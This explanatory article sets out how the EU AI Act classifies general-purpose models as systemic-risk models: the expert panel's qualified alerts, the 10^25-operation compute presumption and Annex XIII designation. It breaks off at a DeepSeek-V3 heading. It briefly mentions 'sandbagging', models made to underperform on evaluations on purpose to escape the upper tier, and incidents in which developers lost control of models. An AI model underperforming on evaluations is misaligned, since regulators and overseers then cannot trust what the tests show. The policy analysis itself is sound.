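# Qualified alerts and the designation of systemic-risk AI models under the EU AI Act

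## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models and the bodies that apply them

A qualified alert is a formal warning about a specific AI model that a panel of 60 independent experts can send to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Article 90 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, gives the panel this power. Alerts concern only general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral train and that chatbots, coding assistants and many other products run on. The panel can use an alert to report either that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or that it belongs in the Act's upper tier, for models with "systemic risk".

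The tier matters because only providers of upper-tier models have to test them for dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. People who suspect a breach of the Act can use the complaint and whistleblower tools that Verdict described when enforcement began in August 2026. But a model can be in the wrong tier without any obvious breach, and then an alert is the only formal way for outside experts to raise the matter with the Commission on their own initiative. The Commission does not have to agree with them. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an alert.

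### Two tiers of duties

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its generality, meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however its developer puts it on the market. Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* reproduces this definition beside the article itself. The model is the trained network, and an AI system is the finished product around it, such as a chatbot with its interface and instructions. The two tiers apply to models, while AI systems have separate categories, including "high-risk", and separate rules.

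The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Article 2 also covers providers outside the EU, so a Californian or Chinese company has the same duties as a French one once its model is on the EU market (see the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

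Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation for it and to give companies that build it into their own products enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Providers must also adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. A developer that releases its model under an open licence can be exempt from some of the documentation requirements, as Arab48 explains in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), but it must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

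Providers of systemic-risk models must meet all of these obligations as well as those in Article 55. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave or find ways to misuse it. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks they find. Verdict gives large-scale harm and misuse in cyberattacks or in biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as examples of what lawmakers had in mind. Providers must also document serious incidents, report them to the authorities, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

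These duties are at stake when the panel argues over a model's tier. If a model outside the upper tier causes a serious incident, Article 55 does not require its provider to report the incident to the Commission or to have run adversarial tests beforehand.

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, and its safety and security chapter is for those in the upper tier. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Signatories must still comply with the law, and signing creates no legal presumption that they do.

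### What training compute measures

A general-purpose AI model can qualify as a systemic-risk model because of its capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

A floating-point number is stored as a few digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, so a small amount of memory can hold very large or very small values. Adding or multiplying two such numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training a language model consists almost entirely of these operations. The model predicts each next piece of a text, and the training program measures the errors and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the network) to improve its predictions slightly. The program repeats this until it has worked through the training data. Training compute is the total number of operations in this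 process.

The figure of 10^25 operations is a total, not a speed. The two are easy to confuse because chip makers quote operations per second in nearly the same abbreviation. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations per second would need 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand such chips working together would need about eleven and a half days.

Engineers often estimate the total from two quantities that a developer knows before training starts. For the standard kind of language model, the number of operations is roughly

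6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens in the training data),

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of a single token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, which makes two operations, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which adds four. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would come to about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens the same model would cross it, at 1.2 × 10^25. The estimate leaves out whatever further training the developer does after this main run, and it does not fit every design, but it gives the scale.

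### The Commission, the AI Office, the Board and the panel

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and it has no separate legal existence. Under the definition in Article 3(47), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*, any reference in the Act to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission. An alert that the panel sends to the AI Office therefore goes to the Commission, which makes any decision that follows.

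The Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models under Article 88, as the recitals of the 2026 amending regulation on EUR-Lex confirm. National authorities therefore cannot step in on models if the Commission does nothing. They supervise most AI systems, but the AI Office supervises systems that a model's provider, or another company in the same group, builds on that model, as well as systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

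The Office has few staff for its work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, from June 2026, reports that 40 of the 140 worked on AI safety. In October, The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* put the total at around 125, and the two reports may count staff differently. Either way, the number of people equipped to assess an alert is probably in the dozens. Legislators seem to have noticed, since a recital in the amending regulation calls on the Commission to give the Office adequate staff and money, including enough permanent employees with technical expertise. Recitals explain a law but are not binding in the way its articles are.

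The European Artificial Intelligence Board brings together representatives of the member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the Commission must inform the Board before it uses its powers to assess the matter raised in an alert, and the AI Office must tell the Board about any measures it then takes under Articles 91 to 94. Article 90 does not give the Board a veto or a vote on the alert. The Advisory Forum, which collects views from industry, civil society and academia, has no power to issue alerts.

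The scientific panel issues qualified alerts. The Commission set out the panel's procedures in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454, published in March 2025. It opened a call for candidates that June and announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel also advises on which models carry systemic risk, helps with evaluation methods and benchmarks, and supports national market surveillance authorities that ask for it.

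Candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and at least four in five members had to come from the EU or from countries in the European Free Trade Association, such as Norway and Switzerland. According to the European Commission's published list, ten of the 60 members come from outside both groups, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Miles Brundage of the United States, and every EU member state has at least one national on the panel. Most members work in universities. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* quotes a rule that members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one during their term, which separates them from the companies they may have to judge. Each member also makes a public declaration of interests.

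The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a professor at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Two more of the centre's academics, José Hernández-Orallo and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, are also members, according to the University of Cambridge.

So far the panel's visible work has been advice. The Commission called a special meeting on 9 October 2026, after a run of incidents in which developers lost control of their models, and the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about those incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes early discussions in Brussels on 23 November about evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons risks and loss of control. In all of this the panel worked with the AI Office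 on matters the Office had already taken up. An alert would let the panel raise a model that the Office had not asked about.

### When the rules began to apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but Article 113 staggers the dates on which its parts apply. The chapters on general-purpose models and on governance have applied since 2 August 2025. The first contains the duties of both tiers and the rules for classifying and designating models, and the second provides for the panel. Article 90 and the Commission's powers to demand information and evaluate models are in another part of the Act, which began to apply only on 2 August 2026.

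For a year, providers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. Even if the Commission had appointed the panel in the summer of 2025, its members could not have issued an alert until August 2026.

Article 111 of the Act as adopted gives providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. A provider's current obligations therefore depend partly on when it released the model.

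The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission's enforcement powers did. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 unchanged. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 29 August, one set on safety and security and another on copyright and training data.

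### From suspicion to designation

Article 90, the designation procedure in Article 52, and the voting rule in the Implementing Regulation govern how a panel member's first doubts about a model can lead to a change in its legal status. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* reproduces the voting rule.

1. Members of the panel come to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that it meets the conditions for the upper tier in Article 51.
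2. The panel sets out the facts and its reasons in writing, and adopts the alert if at least a simple majority of its members supports it.
3. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office. Once it has informed the Board, the Commission may use its powers to look into the matter, for example by demanding documents from the provider or by evaluating the model.
4. The Commission may designate the model as a systemic-risk model, having regard to the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.
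5. The provider then owes the duties of Article 55 as well as those of Article 53, and can later ask the Commission to reassess the designation.

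## High-impact capabilities and the compute presumption

A general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk without an alert or a Commission decision. Under Article 51(1)(a), it qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes from the compute used to train it. If panel members think a model has wrongly been left out of this class, it will usually be one that the presumption did not cover.

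### Capability and risk are different tests

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. To apply the definition, an evaluator needs test results for the model and for the current leading models. The definition does not depend on who uses the model or what harm it could do.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in terms of harm. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) divides the definition into three elements. The risk must be significant for an interest such as public health, security or fundamental rights. It must also be specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on the model. The definition also requires a significant impact on the Union market, which can come from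 the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm.

The two tests can lead to different results. A model that equals the world's best at mathematics passes the first test, but its systemic risk is hard to see if the developer licenses it only to a few universities for checking proofs. An older image model that people use to make fake nude pictures fails the first test, however much harm it does. Hacker and colleagues cite such "nudification" tools as evidence that models well behind the frontier can cause severe harm.

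Much depends on the word "specific", which the same paper suggests could be read in three ways. If it refers to broad categories of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, it excludes almost everything, because older models present those risks too. If it covers any risk that comes from abilities the most advanced models have, such as writing text, it excludes very little. The paper somewhat reluctantly adopts a middle reading, in which a risk is specific if the likelihood and severity of harm, taken together, are markedly greater in the most advanced models. The risk from a model that gives a would-be bioweapons maker much more help than its predecessors did would qualify, but a danger that is equally great in old and new models would not, however large.

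### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is in the upper tier if it meets "any" of two conditions: it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission has designated it by decision. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) takes this wording at face value, so a model with high-impact capabilities needs nothing else to qualify.

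Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for classification, and that the model must also present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they point out, any of the most advanced models would count as systemically risky, even if near-perfect guardrails prevented the harm.

Recital 111 of the Act supports the plainer reading, under which a model "should be considered to present systemic risks" if it has high-impact capabilities, because systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. The European Commission adopted the same view in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). A provider owes the upper-tier duties from the moment its model meets either condition. The Commission also holds that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, and that the safeguards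 are part of how the provider manages them under Article 55. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The best textual support for Hacker and colleagues is Article 52(2), which lets a provider argue that its model, despite its high-impact capabilities, exceptionally does not present systemic risks. That provision would have little purpose if every model with high-impact capabilities presented such risks. But it treats the absence of risk as an exception that the provider must prove. The plain reading therefore seems the better account of which models are in the tier by default. On Hacker and colleagues' reading, the Commission would presumably have to show that a model presented systemic risks before it could hold the provider to Article 55.

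### How the presumption works

Article 51(1)(a) calls for an evaluation with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", but doesn't specify a benchmark or a score. For now, the only numerical threshold is in Article 51(2), which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

Recital 111 describes compute only as one of the relevant approximations for capability. Compute is a practical measure because a provider can estimate it before training starts, and nobody first has to agree on which tests a frontier model should pass.

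The presumption covers models above the compute threshold, but it does not imply that models below it lack high-impact capabilities. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations still meets Article 51(1)(a) if it matches the capabilities of the most advanced models, and its provider then has the additional duties for systemic-risk models.

The Commission may not find out about such a model. Article 52(1) requires notification of any model that meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), but in a footnote to its guidelines the Commission recognises only two triggers until it adopts further criteria. These are crossing the compute threshold and making a sufficiently large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. On that view, the developer in the example does not have to notify the Commission, although its model is in the upper tier. An alert could bring the model to the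 Commission's attention.

In its guidelines, the Commission treats training compute above 10^23 operations, together with the ability to generate language or turn text into images or video, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model's actual capabilities can override this indication. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, so the 10^25 presumption would not apply to it even if its developer used ten times as much compute.

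### What counts as training compute

The 10^25 figure covers more than the main training run. Recital 111 includes compute used for pre-training, generating synthetic data (model-generated text or other material used in training) and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model after the main run). Because listing every such activity is not feasible, the European Commission's guidelines set a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

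For synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, cumulative training compute includes the compute used to generate data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. If it builds a model by merging the parameters of existing models, it must add the compute used to train them.

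Other compute does not count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and red-teaming, which find out what a model can do without improving it;
- exploratory research and failed experiments, where the only gain is what the researchers learned;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training;
- training the "parent" model in distillation, where a developer trains one model to reproduce the behaviour of another.

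The exclusion for distillation could keep a highly capable model below the threshold. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10^25 operations on a large model. It then uses 10^24 to generate private training data with that model and 2 × 10^24 to train a smaller one on the data. The smaller model's total is 3 × 10^24, less than a third of the threshold, although it owes much of its ability to a model trained with five times the threshold. Whether the smaller model also has high-impact capabilities depends on how much of the larger model's ability it retains, which the compute total does not show.

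Providers can estimate the total from the model's size and the amount of training data, with the formula of six operations per parameter per token, or they can work from the hardware. The hardware formula is

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is their peak speed in operations per second and U is the share of that speed they achieve on average. In one of its examples the Commission takes 989 × 10^12 operations per second as the peak for Nvidia's H100 chip and assumes 50% utilisation. On those figures 10^25 operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over 23 days on 10,000 chips.

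The estimate has to be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

A model's total compute can also grow after the main training run. The Commission treats all of a provider's development work on a model after pre-training starts, including work after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The 100-billion-parameter model in the previous section, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, took 9 × 10^24 operations. Another 1.5 × 10^24 used for fine-tuning would bring it to 1.05 × 10^25, and its provider would have to notify the Commission. Providers that start below the threshold are therefore expected to keep monitoring their compute.

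### When another company modifies the model

Different rules apply when a company other than the original provider does the further training. In the European Commission's view, most companies that adapt a model do not become its provider. The indicative test in its guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25.

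A modifier often cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute. In that case the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 if it is not. It made the main test relative because a given change takes more compute in a larger model, so a flat threshold would treat large and small models unequally.

If the original is a systemic-risk model and the modifier passes the one-third test, the Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. A modification can also bring a model that was below the systemic-risk compute threshold above it. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 3 × 10^24, the addition is more than a third of the original compute. The second company becomes the provider of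 a model with a total of 1.1 × 10^25 operations, because the original compute counts too.

The Commission accepted in 2025 that few modifications might reach the threshold of a third of the original model's training compute, and it described the test as mainly forward-looking. It can also be unclear whether a company has changed the model or only the system around it. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) trace this difficulty to inconsistent definitions of "model" and "system" in laws and standards. They propose treating the trained parameters and architecture as the model, and components such as the interface as part of the system.

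### Notification and the provider's counter-argument

Article 52 of the AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission, starting when the model meets the high-impact capabilities requirement or when it becomes known that it will, whichever is earlier. Because developers allocate compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run. A provider that plans to use more than 10^25 operations must therefore notify the Commission before the model exists. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it. A provider that fails to notify risks a fine and designation.

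With the notification, the provider may argue that its model should be an exception. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it can try to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite its training compute, or it can accept that the model has them and try to show that it presents no systemic risk.

For the first argument, the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. Providers should submit benchmark results, or forecast results if training is not finished. The Commission strongly advises them to add details such as the architecture, the number of parameters, the training techniques and the tools the model is expected to use. The Commission also considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, so the presumption is easier to rebut at 1.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations than at 10^26. The provider bears the burden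 of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

The second argument is narrow because the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason. A provider would have to identify something about the model itself that keeps systemic risks from arising, and the guidelines give no example. The developer of the mathematics model might try this argument, but its licence terms would probably not help, since Article 52(2) refers to the model's "specific characteristics".

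Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file, subject to confidentiality. The Commission must also give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

If the Commission rejects the arguments, it confirms the model as a systemic-risk model. The provider's duties apply from when the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a), so a provider that paused its safety work while waiting for an answer would already be in breach. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially or if its information turns out to have been seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also still designate the model later,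 even after accepting the arguments.

### A fixed number and a moving frontier

The threshold is a fixed amount of compute, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that took 10^25 operations at the start takes

10^25 / r^t

after t years. The Act fixes no value for r, and neither do the Commission's guidelines. The table uses rates of 3 and 6 as illustrations.

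| Years later | Compute needed if it falls 3 times a year | Compute needed if it falls 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

After three years, the two rates give results that differ by a factor of eight. At the slower rate, a developer could reproduce the original capability with less than 4% of the original compute. At the faster rate, it would need so little that the model would fall below even the 10^23 indicator for counting as general-purpose. Real progress is less regular and differs between tasks, so a rate measured on one benchmark may not hold on another. Hacker and colleagues give no annual rate, but they report that advances in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and in compute efficiency had challenged the threshold even before the EU properly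 implemented it.

The arithmetic alone does not show that the threshold is too high, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models at the time. The European Commission expects the required level of capability to rise. A model trained with 4 × 10^23 operations that matches a three-year-old frontier model is efficient but probably does not have high-impact capabilities.

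The presumption misses a high-impact model only if a developer matches the current leaders with less than 10^25 operations. If the leaders use 10^26, that developer must be at least ten times as efficient, a lead of about 2.1 years at the slower rate of progress or 1.3 years at the faster one. Such a lead would be hard to keep for long, since the leaders can adopt better methods too. Distillation is a more plausible way to match them below the threshold, because the parent model's training compute does not count toward it.

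Under the moving definition, older models can lose their systemic-risk classification although their risks and uses have not changed, which Hacker and colleagues call a "moving target problem". A model that could help someone make a weapon in 2024 can give the same help in 2027, even if newer models are better at it. Models that providers have already notified do not lose the classification automatically. Article 52(2) lets a provider argue against classification when it notifies, but Article 52 has no procedure for a notified model to leave the tier later just because others have overtaken it. The problem is more serious for a new model that matches older frontier models but was trained with compute below the threshold, since its provider has nothing to notify and the model may not meet the definition of high-impact capabilities either.

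Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts (binding rules it makes under powers granted by the legislature) to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. Article 97 gives it this power for five years from 1 August 2024, and the period renews itself unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The compute threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. It is not obvious whether the Commission should raise or lower it. A lower threshold would catch more of the capable models trained with less compute, but it would also cover many models nowhere near the frontier, and their providers would then have to rebut the presumption one by one. A higher threshold would follow the leading models more closely but miss more of the efficient ones. Benchmarks would measure capability more directly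 than a compute threshold, but the Commission would have to choose the tests and keep replacing them as models improved.

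## Designation by the Commission under Annex XIII

The Commission can designate a model as one with systemic risk even if the compute presumption does not cover it. It can do so when a model already qualifies but the Commission has not been notified of it, or when the Commission judges a model to be equivalent to those with high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for judging equivalence.

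### Unnotified models and equivalent models

Under the last sentence of Article 52(1), the Commission may designate a general-purpose model if it becomes aware that the model presents systemic risks and nobody has notified it of the model. According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, either nobody knew that the model met the requirements or the provider failed to notify the Commission.

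Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and doesn't notify the Commission. On the Commission's reading, the model has been a systemic-risk model since its training passed 10^25 operations, and designation records that status. The Commission would mainly have to establish the compute total, because models above that threshold are presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

Under Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4), the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk if it finds, having regard to Annex XIII, that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" high-impact capabilities. The decision itself classifies the model, so the provider has no extra duties until it is made. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, although Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about concrete risks.

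Some models fit both provisions, such as the model in the previous section that matches the current leaders with 8 × 10^24 operations. The provider's duties would begin with the decision if the Commission designated the model under Annex XIII, but would otherwise date back to when the model first qualified. The reassessment procedure covers only designations under Article 52(4). Annex XIII looks like the safer basis for the Commission, which can rely on several kinds of evidence and does not have to prove that the model matched the frontier on a particular date.

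Both provisions use the word "may". Even if the Commission is convinced that a model qualifies, neither provision obliges it to designate.

### Parameters, data and compute

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has published the most detailed work on how to apply the criteria. It ran a pool of outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025, and their six studies appeared in October 2025 (Joint Research Centre, 2025). The studies give the experts' own opinions and do not commit the Commission.

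The first criterion in *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by Prighter, is the number of parameters. Larger models of the same design tend to be more capable, but parameter counts are less comparable across designs. DeepSeek-V3, a language model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. A conventional model with 100 billion parameters is much smaller but does more than twice as much arithmetic per token.

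The second criterion is the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens. Size is easy to count, but quality has no standard unit. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) point out in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* that capability can depend greatly on data quality, which a compute total does not capture. Token counts are also hard to compare across types of data, because a token may represent a single amino acid in protein data but is often a whole word in English text.

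Training compute is the third criterion. The Act sets no compute threshold below 10^25 operations, so the Commission can treat compute as a matter of degree, with 9 × 10^24 operations supporting designation more strongly than 10^24. If the number of operations is unknown, the Commission can use estimated cost, training time or energy consumption instead. These substitutes can vary even when the amount of computation is the same. If the rental price of chips doubles, the same training run costs twice as much, and newer chips use less energy for the same arithmetic.

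*Training compute thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre, compares hardware-based and parameter-based estimates of training compute. The study recommends standard estimation methods, because complex architectures make compute hard to estimate. It also recommends that providers notify when they commit resources to the main training run, and that regulators review the threshold regularly.

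The first three criteria overlap, since compute depends largely on the number of parameters and tokens. If the Commission treated a large model, a large dataset and a large compute total as three separate reasons for designation, it would count much of the same evidence more than once.

### Modalities and capabilities

The fourth criterion covers a model's input and output modalities, such as text to text or text to image. It includes the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each modality, and specific types of input and output, such as biological sequences. In principle, this lets the Commission compare an image model with the best image models, but the Act doesn't set thresholds for each modality.

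A model's modality labels can be a poor guide to what it can do. Scientists write DNA and proteins as strings of letters, so a model labeled "text" can work with biological sequences if it has trained on enough of them. A model that handles text, images and sound may do all three badly.

The fifth criterion, benchmarks and other evaluations, comes closest to measuring equivalence directly. It includes how many tasks a model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a way to turn such evidence into a single test:

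1. Evaluators run the model on a diverse set of benchmarks. The proposed set includes MMLU-Pro (questions across many academic subjects), GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science), the hardest problems in MATH, and HumanEval (short programming tasks).
2. They combine the scores using weights from principal component analysis, a statistical method that replaces many correlated measurements with a few combined ones. Earlier research on language models found that three such components explained 97% of the variation in benchmark results.
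3. They compare the combined score with that of a reference model, which the regulator chooses on legal, policy and risk grounds. The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration.

Testing would stop early for a model that did poorly on individual benchmarks, so providers of weak models would not have to run the full set. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and the reference model every six months. They also propose safeguards against "sandbagging", where a provider makes its model underperform on purpose to stay below the threshold.

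The method has limits that matter for designation. The worked example covers autonomy poorly because it uses only four benchmarks, all made up of questions or short problems, and none tests whether a model can carry out a long task on its own. The fuller set adds software-engineering and machine-learning tasks. The benchmarks must also suit the model, and Hobbhahn and colleagues note that coding tests would not help evaluators assess biological capabilities.

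Tools are a further complication because they are usually part of the system around a model. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* that web search or a calculator can let a model do tasks it could not do alone. They suggest that policymakers decide which of these tools a model should have during testing. Without such a rule, two evaluators could test the same model and reach different conclusions about its abilities.

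### Business users and end users

The sixth criterion is whether a model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to meet this criterion once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Because the wording is "made available to" rather than "used by", a model that a cloud company offers to all its business customers might reach that threshold even if few of them ever try it.

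The seventh criterion is the number of registered end users, for which the Annex gives no figure. Registered users are easier to count, but this number leaves out anyone who uses a chatbot without an account. It can also leave out most users of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because a company that runs the model on its own servers does not have to register with the developer.

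Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Reading an article the model wrote does not count, because otherwise nearly every internet user would be within reach of every major model. They reject download counts, GitHub stars and news coverage as substitutes, since none shows how many people in the EU use a model in a given month. Surveys would not work either, because people often know they use ChatGPT but not which model answers them.

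Röttger and colleagues propose that companies hosting models report user numbers each month. For each model, a company would count the registered users who sent more than a set number of requests, the internet addresses of unregistered users who did the same, and the users of its programming interface (API). The API count alone would be too low, because one API customer may run an app with a million users, so the company behind that app would report its own users. A few people would be counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect this to be negligible.

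Röttger and colleagues expect a reporting threshold in the thousands of users to cover hundreds of companies, and suggest that reach might become relevant to systemic risk only when it affects millions of people. That is much higher than the Annex's threshold of 10,000 business users, though the two figures count different things. They leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand these reports. For now, the Commission would probably have to ask individual providers for their figures.

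### Whether one criterion is enough

The Commission "shall take into account" the criteria in Annex XIII, but the Annex does not weight them or require a model to meet a minimum number. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of them. The natural reading is that the Commission must consider all seven, and that a weak result on one does not rule out designation. A small model with very strong benchmark results could qualify, because Article 51(1)(b) covers models with capabilities equivalent to those in Article 51(1)(a). A large parameter count alone would be a poor basis for designation, because it is only indirect evidence of capability.

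The hardest question is whether the Commission could designate a model because of its reach alone. For example, if 15,000 European businesses used an older language model that was well behind the frontier, the Annex would presume that the model has a high impact on the internal market.

The Act's wording gives some support to designating a model for its reach without high-impact capabilities. Article 51(1)(b) refers to capabilities "or" an impact, and recital 111 treats a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. A European Commission Q&A describes designation as a way to capture models with an impact equivalent to that of the most advanced models, and gives the number of users as one criterion. The drafting history is mixed. A 2023 compromise text from the Council of the European Union classified models by thresholds for training compute and number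 of business users. In the final Act, the compute threshold stayed in Article 51, while the number of business users moved to Annex XIII, where it still creates a presumption, but only about one of the seven criteria.

The main argument against designating an older, widely used model is that Article 3(65) defines systemic risk to cover only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues regard Annex XIII as broader than the compute threshold but still tied to a concept of systemic risk that depends on the most advanced models. On that view, a provider could argue that its older model poses no systemic risk, however many people use it.

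A further practical objection is that the upper-tier duties only partly suit the risks that Röttger and colleagues attribute to reach. These risks come mainly from bias, such as a popular chatbot that gradually shifts its users' political views. Röttger and colleagues think they are probably less severe than the risks from frontier capabilities, but almost certainly already occurring. Most of the duties could apply to them, for example through bias tests in a provider's risk reports, but protecting a model's parameters from theft would do little about political bias. The code of practice concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and only the last of these resembles the risks from reach.

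Reach alone is therefore a weak basis for designation, although the text does not clearly exclude it. Reach would count for more if a model's capabilities were close to the frontier but not clearly equal to it, because the Commission could then argue that wide use made up for the gap. The Commission could also settle how much reach counts by delegated act, since Article 52(4) empowers it to specify and update Annex XIII.

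### Two models below the threshold

ESM3 and DeepSeek-V3 illustrate how the criteria might apply. ESM3 is a family of protein models from the US company EvolutionaryScale. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the Commission should designate it. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 come from the technical report DeepSeek published with the model, except the compute total, which is estimated from those figures.

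| Criterion | ESM3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.4, 7 or 98 billion | 671 billion, about 37 billion active per token |
| Training data | 771 billion tokens | 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Training compute | 1.07 × 10^24 operations | about 3.3 × 10^24 operations |
| Modalities | Protein sequence, structure and function | Text to text |
| Capabilities | Frontier results in protein design | Above GPT-4o on several general benchmarks |
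| Business users in the EU | No public count | No public count |
| Registered end users | No public count | No public count |

### DeepSeek-V3

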